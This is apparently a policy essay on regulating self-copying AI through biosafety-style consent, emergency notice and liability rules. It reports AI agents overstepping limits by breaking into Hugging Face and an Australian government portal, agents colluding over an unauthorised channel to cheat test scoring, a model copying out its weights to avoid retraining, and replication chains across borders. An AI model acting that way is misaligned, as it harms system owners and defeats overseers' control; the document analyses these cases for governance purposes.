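UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tracked the skills an AI system needs to copy itself since 2023. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tests models on 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, taking model weights, running them on new computers and persisting there. On 15 of the 20 families of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had more than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of tries has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in ten.

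According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the best results on the UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Those findings date from December 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

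UK AISI's benchmark tests the steps of self-copying separately, often with simulated banks and cloud providers. The institute presents it as a way to show that a model *cannot* copy itself, since a model that fails at the steps will very likely fail at the whole task. Passing every step does not prove that a model can copy itself, so the benchmark was most useful when scores were low. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) still estimates the ability to self-copy by combining scores on separate steps.

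In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether AI agents could break into another machine, put a model on it and get the new copy to answer requests. Some models often refused the task, so their success rates depend on whether refusals count as failures.

| Model and release date | Whose weights it copied | Successes, excluding refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
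| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 16 of 59 |

Strictly speaking, only the Qwen models copied themselves, because Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights. The results for Claude and GPT measure how well they could install a model on someone else's computer. Claude's success rate, excluding refusals, rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months.

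In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a server in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, the American copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy copied itself to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. In the main test, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of the runs it did not refuse. If each step in the chain were as hard as that test, three successes in a row would happen about 4 per cent of the time.

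Each link of that chain combined three of the four events. An agent acted on a computer in another country, stored weights there and started a copy. That copy then became the agent for the next link, so "home" is a poor guide to jurisdiction. Canada could investigate the first machine, but the agent that made the copy in India was running in Finland.

The laboratory conditions were easy:

- The researchers had built each target with one known type of weakness and none of the usual defences.
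- They told the agents which machine to attack and instructed them to copy a model onto it.
- Every target had powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have.

Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using self-copying agents than about models escaping on their own.

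*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" and conflicting. It weighed RepliBench against a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, in which a Qwen model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts when it already had access to the target. Neither showed a model sustaining itself against realistic obstacles, such as finding its own computing power while evading detection. The review did not weigh the Palisade tests, which fill part of that gap but leave out most of the obstacles.

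Whether models would try without instructions is a separate question. In an experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent. Particular circumstances can therefore produce the behaviour, but the experiment did not measure how often they would arise in ordinary use.

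### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which had real defences. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI's research environment, which was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, and OpenAI's longer technical report also implicates the released model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

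Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated over a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it.

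Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems. According to OpenAI, they took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used an account at another, unnamed company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with its public models.

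The published accounts do not describe any model copying its own weights. The agents sent out messages, credentials and code, and left a small control program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched their commands. Hugging Face described the attackers' control system as "self-migrating", but the term refers to the means of sending commands. The models apparently kept running at OpenAI throughout. This does not rule out that weights left OpenAI, but none of the agents' known actions required it.

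If a border was crossed, the incident therefore best fits the case of an agent at home acting on a computer abroad, but the servers' locations are not publicly established. OpenAI's technical account identifies the machines by owner, not by country, and Hugging Face has offices in both New York and Paris. If all the servers were in the United States, this was a domestic break-in, but if any was in France, French authorities could also claim jurisdiction. There is no known evidence that weights were stored abroad, that a copy ran abroad or that a foreign user reached a model at home.

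OpenAI could stop the models because they stayed on its own computers. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away their weights. Six days later it found and shut down another version that it had missed. So a company can overlook a copy even on its own computers, and OpenAI could not have shut down a copy on someone else's server in the same way.

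Export controls on weights would not have prevented the attack, since no weights are known to have moved. Hugging Face also could not have told the authorities at first which country to contact. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it had already reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

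## Could states require consent before a self-copying AI system enters?

A government could require a company to ask before it installs an AI model on servers in the country, much as Kenya can require a seed company to ask. A model that copies itself is a harder case. The Protocol's consent procedure takes four things for granted, and self-copying undermines each of them to some degree:

- somebody sends the organism and knows that it is going;
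- officials can recognise it;
- there is time between the request and the arrival;
- an authority that says no can keep it out.

### Who would ask

The Protocol defines an exporter as a "legal or natural person" who arranges an organism's export. An American company that installs its model in a Frankfurt data centre fits that description, and somebody who tells an agent to copy itself abroad probably does too. The researchers in the Palisade demonstration had planned the chain of copies from Canada to India, so a court could treat them as having arranged every transfer.

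If nobody instructed an AI system to copy itself into another country, there is no exporter, because a model is not a legal person. A law could treat the developer as the exporter, but that would settle only who is responsible, because the developer cannot file a notice about a movement it does not know of. The Protocol has the same limit when a modified mosquito flies across a border, and in that case it relies on a warning afterwards instead of consent.

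### What officials would look for

A laboratory can recognise MON 810 maize after years of crossbreeding because the plants inherit the same inserted DNA. The nearest equivalent for a file is a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Identical copies of a model have the same hash, so an official with a list of hashes could quickly check a disk. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and users often change nearly all of them by training the model further or rounding its numbers to shrink the file. The altered model may be just as able to copy itself. An investigator could still identify it by comparing its answers with the original's, but would have to find it running first.

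Officials watching the network would see even less. Senders normally encrypt their files, and an encrypted model looks like any other encrypted data.

It is also hard to say which models the rule should cover. Whether maize is a living modified organism (LMO) depends on how it was made, which does not change, but a model's ability to copy itself depends partly on its harness. A government could list the models that pass a self-copying test, but a model that failed might pass with a better harness months after it had entered the country.

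### Thirteen minutes against 270 days

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored as one byte. The file is a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a line that carries 10 billion bits a second would move it in a little over 13 minutes. The Protocol allows 270 days for a decision, about 29,000 times as long. A smaller model such as Qwen3.6-27B, stored the same way, would take 22 seconds.

This comparison exaggerates the problem for deliberate transfers. Seed can fly from Johannesburg to Nairobi in about four hours, and the Protocol has never depended on slow transport. The 270-day decision period protects Kenya because the exporter holds the seed back until it gets an answer, and a company can hold back a file just as easily.

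If nobody holds the file back, the authority has 13 minutes to notice the transfer and decide on it. The Palisade chain crossed three borders in under three hours, while the Protocol gives an authority 90 days just to acknowledge a notification.

The long decision period causes a different problem for companies that do seek consent. If Anthropic had notified a country of Claude Opus 4 when it came out in May 2025, the answer would have been due in February 2026, the month Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often than Opus 4 in the Palisade tests, so even an accurate assessment of the older model would have been of little use for the newer one.

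Article 13 offers a faster route by letting a country accept certain imports at the same time as it is notified of them. That could suit minor updates to a model the country has already approved, but it would be a poor choice for a new model with much greater abilities.

### Whether a refusal would hold

A refusal is effective against people and companies the authority can reach. Germany can fine a developer that sells there and order a data centre to delete a file. It can do much less about a copy on a hacked machine whose owner doesn't know it is there.

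Article 25's remedies for an illegal shipment are return or destruction, and neither suits files well. Returning a file serves no purpose because the sender still has the original. Destruction is possible, but the authority would have to know how many copies exist, and any copy it finds may already have made others.

Some governments could not enforce a refusal even against a company. Many of the Protocol's Parties already lack money for biosafety, and far fewer people can inspect an AI model than can test maize for genetic modification.

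### Rules that do not need a border

Several of the Protocol's other rules would work better for AI than its consent procedure would, because they apply before anything crosses a border or do not depend on a crossing.

Article 16(3) gives risk assessment before first release as an example of how a country can prevent unintentional movements. The assessment steps in Annex III fit an AI model reasonably well. An assessor would compare the model with its predecessor in the same harness, identify new abilities such as breaking into servers, and estimate how likely the model is to use them given its network access and credentials. A country could rely more on foreign tests than it can for crops, whose effects depend on where they grow, because the same weights running on the same software behave in much the same way everywhere.

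For AI, an assessment before commercial release can come too late. OpenAI attributed most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to an unreleased model that it was testing internally. The assessment would have to take place before the developer gives a model tools and a possible route to the internet.

The Protocol's exemption for contained use depends on measures that "effectively limit" an organism's contact with the outside. A similar rule could let a company test a model abroad without a long procedure if the model had no internet access and the company had secured its weights. OpenAI's test environment would not have met the "effectively" requirement, however careful its design, because it failed to keep its agents off the internet.

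Most commercial AI would fall between containment and release. The weights stay on the company's servers, but millions of people use the model remotely, and some let it act on their own computers. The Protocol has no category for an organism that is contained but can act outside its containment, so the standards would have to specify which tools such a model may use.

Governments could post their assessments, approvals and refusals for each model in a shared register, as they do for modified crops on the Biosafety Clearing-House. Developers could be required to declare earlier refusals, as seed exporters are, in case a government had not posted them. The register could also hold hashes and test results that help data centres recognise a model. Many governments post to the Clearing-House late or not at all, and nine months is a long time in AI, which suggests setting a deadline for every kind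 of record.

No technical obstacle prevents a country from refusing a model on incomplete evidence. The argument is about whether it should. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it *obliges* states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The Protocol, which the paper cites among the treaties that recognise precaution, only permits a country to act.

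Their claim about existing law is ambitious. They note that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle means, and the 2011 international seabed tribunal opinion they cite refers only to "a trend" towards making precaution customary law. They also count extinction by AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. Opponents of regulation emphasise that dispute. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the fears behind a Californian AI safety bill as "speculative fiction", and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of precaution are paralysing because they forbid both action and inaction.

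The ability to self-copy gives a cautious government a stronger basis for refusing an AI model. Article 10(6) seems to require an identifiable harm. A model installing itself on other people's servers is one, and researchers have demonstrated this ability in a laboratory. The government could refuse the model on that basis without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Consent at release or at the host

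If the border is a poor place to require consent, a government could require it earlier, when the developer releases the model, or later, when a data centre runs it. The results differ for a company that installs its own model abroad, a model that copies itself, and weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

| Where the state requires consent | A company installs its model abroad | A model copies itself to a hacked machine | Anyone can download the weights |
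|---|---|---|---|
| At the border | Works if the company files a notice | Nobody files a notice | The publisher does not know who will download the file, or where |
| At the developer's release | Works, but the developer's own government decides | Helps only if the assessment found the ability in time | Last chance to refuse, for every country at once |
| At the host | Works through the data centre's permit | The machine's owner is unaware of the copy | Works for hosts that check what they run |

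Asking for consent at release would let a regulator deal with dozens of applicants instead of millions of computers, because few companies train the most capable models. But the developer's government would be deciding for everyone, as Uganda would be deciding for Kenya if it released a gene drive. Other countries would want a say, and a developer might move to a country with looser rules.

That decision is close to final once a model's weights are published. A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model or restrict what it does. After the weights are public, people keep their own copies, and a self-copying agent can download another set from a public server, as some did in the Palisade tests. The Protocol's rule for grain requires a government to notify other countries within 15 days after it approves a new crop. That is soon enough for soybeans, which take weeks to ship,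 but notice about published weights would have to come before the release.

A waiting period would help, like the observation period that Article 16(4) links to an organism's life cycle or generation time. A developer could first offer a model through its own servers, where it can shut the model down, and publish the weights months later if nothing alarming has emerged. The time outside users take to discover what a new model can do would be a better guide to the length of the wait than generation time, because the Palisade copies took less than an hour each.

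Delay has drawbacks, since published weights let researchers examine a model and let poorer countries run it without paying a foreign company. A government that thinks self-copying still happens mostly in laboratories could reasonably decide that these benefits outweigh the risk.

Requiring consent at the host has the opposite strengths. A copy needs processors wherever its weights came from, and the data centres that supply them can be identified by their address, owner and electricity use. A country could require operators to verify their customers, obtain a permit before running a listed model and report machines that run unexplained AI workloads. This is the only one of the three approaches that would still work after a model's weights were published. It could also catch a copy that had rented its server with stolen money, since the operator might check the customer's identity.

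But operators often cannot see what their customers run, and many customers would object if operators could. A host rule also does little about small models. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single processor, so it could run on a workstation at a university or games studio that has never heard of the permit. The two approaches address different failures, and a government worried about self-copying would probably want both.

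### What existing proposals borrow

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for international AI bodies, based on seven models of institution. None of the proposals below adopts the Protocol's country-by-country consent, and most draw on arms control, aviation or finance instead.

The fullest discussion of the Protocol is Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, written before the Supplementary Protocol on liability entered into force. Wilson considered whether existing treaties could prevent a global catastrophe caused by bioengineering, and found the Protocol too focused on trade and too discretionary. The first criticism is overstated, because he quotes Article 4 as covering the "transboundary development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of modified organisms,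 but those activities come from Article 2, which does not limit them to cross-border cases. The second is sound, because letting each country decide which risks are acceptable is a weak arrangement for an accident that could harm every country.

Wilson therefore proposed a new treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. An expert body would decide when there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. States would then have to restrict it, and its developers would have to rebut the concern before they continued. Member states could overrule the experts by vote. Laboratories doing dangerous work would register internationally, give notice of certain activities and open their records to inspectors. Another body could require scientists to redact dangerous details from their publications, but could not suppress a paper altogether.

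That last power would apply directly to published AI weights, but redaction is a poor fit because a model with part of its weights missing generally does not work. The regulator would have to either allow the whole file or withhold it. Wilson's expert body would also face resistance, because he asks governments to accept binding decisions, and the Protocol's Parties fought even over voluntary guidance on risk assessment.

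*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of models. It would check whether each country's regulators met minimum standards, and those regulators would supervise the companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. The report borrows from the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering.

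A ban on importing goods made with uncertified AI would differ from the Cartagena Protocol, which lets its Parties trade with non-Parties. The threat of losing markets would give outsiders a reason to join, as similar penalties did for the Montreal Protocol on ozone. But customs officers would have trouble enforcing the ban, because a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. They would have to rely on paperwork, as with "may contain" labels for grain. Controls on chips would be easier to apply.

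Scientists from several countries proposed the most direct rule on self-copying at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The rule requires consent from a person rather than a state, so it would apply even to a copy that stayed in the same building. The statement also asks governments to register powerful models and training runs, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the red lines.

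The wording covers what a system is *able* to do, whether or not it has done it. On that reading, Qwen3.6-27B would break the rule because it copied itself without human help in the Palisade demonstration, even though the researchers had approved the copying. A government that adopted the rule today would have to decide what to do about models that already break it and that anyone can download.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Before any run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in its jurisdiction, a country would have to notify a new international agency.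 If the agency did not answer within 30 days, the run would count as approved, whereas under the Cartagena Protocol silence never counts as consent to an import of seed. But the agency could extend the 30 days indefinitely, and could order a pause once training had begun.

The draft treaty comes closest to border consent in its rules on chips. Countries would have to give the agency 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and a chance to observe the transfer. Sales to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused. These rules are workable because chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Most of the precedents the draft cites are treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The draft would also allow military action against a country that was building superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined the treaty.

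MIRI's draft is aimed at the training of new models and would leave a gap for copies of existing ones. It would require monitoring only for groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the terabyte model from the earlier example. A copy could therefore run on hardware that the agency did not monitor. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposed a limit on computing power, but a cap on training would not stop a finished model from copying itself either.

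### Objections to a consent rule

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single global AI institution had faded because the problems, actors and politics were too varied. A rule on self-copying would avoid part of that objection, since it concerns one ability and not the whole technology. It could also sit within a broader agreement. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favour a framework convention on AI with a wide scope and specific duties only where states already agree. The Convention on Biological Diversity and its Cartagena Protocol have a somewhat similar structure. But the Beijing red line was an agreement among scientists, and governments may be less united.

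Another objection is the number of assessments required. If developers released 20 capable models a year and each of the Protocol's 173 Parties assessed every one separately, there would be 3,460 assessments a year, most of them repeating the same tests. Countries could greatly reduce this work by accepting one another's results, but most would then be trusting assessments from the few countries with skilled evaluators, several of which are also home to the developers.

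The hardest objection is that a refusal may not protect the country that makes it. A modified maize that Kenya refuses stays out of Kenyan fields unless somebody smuggles it in or pollen drifts over the border, but a copy of a refused AI model in Finland can still attack a Kenyan bank over the internet. Supporters can answer that each country that supervises its data centres leaves a runaway copy fewer places to run. That is a good reason for many countries to act together, but it gives Kenya little reason to act alone. Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries, which would at least let Kenya penalise Finland for lax supervision, though Finland would hardly worry about a Kenyan import ban unless larger markets joined it.

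## Could emergency notice and liability work for self-copying AI?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia. Although the agent did not copy itself, it acted in another country without permission, and no treaty or law clearly required anyone to warn that country.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research per-person government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, explains that the model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics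 Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for public health insurance. It read internal files and wrote some of its own. The portal holds aggregate figures, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the agent reached patient records.

In November a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

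| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. | 92 |
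| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public. | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted it to review earlier activity. Services Australia had not noticed the breach. OpenAI then waited another 29 days. During that time its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister without mentioning it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

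The notice was poor. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

### Which state would have owed the warning

Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol requires a government to warn countries that could be affected as soon as it knows of a dangerous escape of a modified organism. If a similar rule had covered AI, the United States would probably have owed Australia a warning, because the agent probably ran in the United States. But the duty would have started only when the US government knew, and there is no public sign that it knew before Australia did. OpenAI could therefore have stayed silent for 83 days without putting the United States in breach.

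A rule for AI would need an earlier step requiring the developer to tell somebody within days. The Supplementary Protocol on liability comes closer to this. It requires the operator to inform the competent authority immediately, but only once there is damage.

Article 17's threshold would also have been a problem, because the article covers only escapes likely to cause significant harm. Albanese described the direct implications of the breach as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An AI rule would work better if specific events triggered it, such as unauthorised access to a computer or a copy running outside the developer's control. A company can tell from its own records that its agent ran commands on a foreign server, but it can't easily judge how much that matters to the server's owner. The drawback is that governments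 would receive many trivial notices.

With a self-copying system, it may be impossible to say which state should give the warning. In the Palisade demonstration, the first agent ran in Canada, the agent that made the last copy ran in Finland, and a Chinese company had trained the model. Finnish officials would have had no reason to know about the agent running there. A workable rule would require any state that learns of an uncontrolled copy to warn every other state, since nobody could be sure where the copies had gone.

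The first warning should go through a confidential network rather than a public register like the Biosafety Clearing-House, because criminals could learn the method from a notice that describes how an agent got into a server. The Protocol's requirement that every Party name an emergency contact point is worth copying, though. It costs almost nothing, and it would have kept OpenAI's email out of the public inbox.

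Nuclear accidents provide a precedent for a treaty on early warning. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify other countries if a nuclear accident may physically affect them. Neighbours can check compliance by measuring radiation. But a government that relied on its own instruments to detect an AI agent might wait a long time, as Services Australia did.

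### Who has to report an AI incident now

Many cybersecurity laws require the victim to report an incident. Australia, for instance, requires this of certain operators of critical infrastructure, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. Such laws do not help when the victim has not noticed the incident. The newer rules for AI put the duty to report on developers.

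| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does it reach an affected foreign state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the gravest disruption of infrastructure | The authority of the member state where the incident happened | Only inside the EU |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only inside the EU |
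| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable public authority | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office | No |
| US–China channel, announced in September 2026 | None published | The other government | Only if that state is China or the United States |

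The EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and it is the only one of these rules that explicitly covers self-copying. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and its examples include a model that copies out its own weights. The report goes to the AI Office in Brussels, which would have no duty under the Act to tell the Indian government if the copy were in India.

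California's law covers a narrow range of incidents. The theft or escape of a model's weights, or a loss of control, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. A model could therefore copy itself to Finland and remain there for a year without triggering a report, as long as it did no harm. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the federal government, but the law does not provide for sending them abroad. New York's list of incidents is largely the same.

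None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. California's definition did not cover it because nobody was hurt, and New York's law had not taken effect. The EU's Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and this model was never meant for the market. A regulator could answer that signatories of the code promised to manage risks throughout a model's development, but it would struggle to show that the EU had jurisdiction over a server in Australia. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

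The US–China channel directly connects the two governments that oversee most of the companies training the most capable models. President Trump's administration announced it on 25 September 2026, after his summit with Xi Jinping. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an agent from one country damaged a network in the other and the damage looked like a deliberate attack. But neither government appears to have published a list of incidents it must report, and Australia would have learned nothing through the channel.

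A country can also act without a treaty by putting the duty on any developer that does business there, as Australia plans to do. Its government accepted 18 recommendations in November 2026 and intends to introduce a bill in 2027, with a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report quickly. Albanese described the reporting as mandatory, but the recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

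According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the length of the reporting period is still unclear, and companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. Protection gives companies a reason to come forward, but five vague paragraphs sent to a public inbox should not be enough to earn it. The Protocol's list of details for an emergency notice could be adapted to AI fairly easily. A company would report which model was involved, what it did and when, which credentials it held, and how to recognise other copies.

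This approach suits a rich country where developers want to keep selling. It offers little to a small state where OpenAI has no office and few customers. A developer whose agent had reached servers in 60 countries might also have to file 60 forms, each with its own deadline.

### Who controls a copy on somebody else's server

Suppose an American company's private model copies itself onto a workstation at a games studio in Finland. From there the copy breaks into a Kenyan bank and corrupts its payment records. Under the Supplementary Protocol, the "operator" is whoever has direct or indirect control of the organism. Several people could fit a similar definition for AI.

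| Person | What they can still control | Objection to making them pay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The original weights, and the records that could help identify the copy | It cannot reach the workstation |
| The customer who gave the agent its task | The task and the credentials supplied with it | The task may have been harmless |
| The games studio | The machine, and therefore that one copy | It is a victim of the break-in |
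| The landlord or cloud company that houses the machine | Power and network connection | It may have no right to look inside |

If control means the power to stop the copy today, the operator is the studio whose machine is running it, rather than the developer. That result is perverse, and it would fit biosafety badly, since the owner of a flooded hatchery still has to net the fish that escaped into the lake, despite no longer controlling them. The sensible reading for AI is that whoever controlled the system just before it escaped stays responsible for it. The studio would have a smaller duty to disconnect the machine and keep the evidence once somebody tells it what is running there.

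Published weights break this chain, because Alibaba no longer controls the copies of Qwen that people have downloaded, and one of those people may have started the agent. If that person can be identified, as Palisade's researchers could, a court has an obvious operator to hold liable. Otherwise, either the publisher is liable or nobody is. Holding the publisher liable would make developers think hard before releasing a model that can copy itself, but it would probably also end much of the publication of capable models, including those that never do any harm.

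### Deleting copies and proving who did the damage

No developer could promise to delete every copy. In July, OpenAI overlooked a version of its research model on its own computers. Finding most of the copies elsewhere may not be enough. Suppose there are 100 copies, each makes one more every week, and a search removes 95. The remaining five become 160 in five weeks. A partial clean-up makes an oil spill smaller, but with self-copying software it may only delay the spread.

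The Supplementary Protocol requires reasonable measures, which is more realistic than requiring eradication. A developer could revoke the agent's credentials, help hosts recognise the model, warn the owners of machines the agent had probed, and pay for the search. An authority could do this work itself and charge the developer. The developer would want a cap on that charge, because a search for copies could continue indefinitely.

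Deletion can also destroy the evidence. The Kenyan bank would have to prove that the copy in Finland corrupted its records, that the copy came from the American company's model, and, under ordinary negligence law, that the company's carelessness let it escape. Proving the first depends on logs at the bank and the studio. Proving the second may be easy if the weights on the workstation exactly match the company's file, and difficult if somebody has altered them. If the weights are public, a match identifies the model but not the person who ran it.

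The developer holds most of the evidence for the third link. In the Medicare case, Australia learned of the breach from a company's search through what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. A victim without access to such records would find it very hard to show what went wrong, so rules on disclosure and on who has to prove what matter at least as much as the choice between fault and strict liability.

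### What would count as damage

The Supplementary Protocol covers only significant harm to biodiversity, so an AI version would need its own list of harms. The Medicare breach shows that small cases are hard to judge. The agent read aggregate statistics and internal files, and the main consequence was that officials had to investigate and repair the portal. The cost of that work should probably count as harm, because it is measurable and the victim could not reasonably avoid it.

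The cost of unwanted computing can be measured too. If a copy occupied eight processors worth 2 dollars an hour each for 30 days, it would use 11,520 dollars' worth of somebody else's computing time. A treaty limited to "significant" damage might not cover such a modest sum, but 1,000 such copies would use about 11.5 million dollars' worth.

The Supplementary Protocol requires operators to restore biodiversity to its earlier condition, which nobody may have recorded. This rule would be easier to apply to damaged computer data, because a bank normally has backups that show exactly what its records contained. It would not work for secrets, because no response measure can make a stolen file private again.

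The Supplementary Protocol's duty to act when there is a "sufficient likelihood" of damage also suits self-copying AI. An unauthorised copy that can break into other machines would seem to meet that test before it had done anything else.

### Liability law as it stands

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, claimants can usually claim against its EU importer or representative.

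These rules solve much of the problem of proof, but they help few of the likely victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they did not use for professional purposes. In the example, neither the Kenyan bank nor the Finnish studio could use the directive, but a Finnish family whose photographs the copy had destroyed might. Even then, the company could defend itself by showing that it had never put the model on the market, which would rule out claims over a model that escaped from a laboratory before its release. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

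The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people and businesses suing under national fault rules by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the proposal duplicated the AI Act and the product rules. Its defenders pointed to the claims those rules leave out. The bank's claim is one example, though the bank would still have had to prove fault under the proposal.

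American victims rely mainly on state law. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the most obvious defense in a case about a self-copying model. The claimant must still show that the defendant was careless or liable on some other ground.

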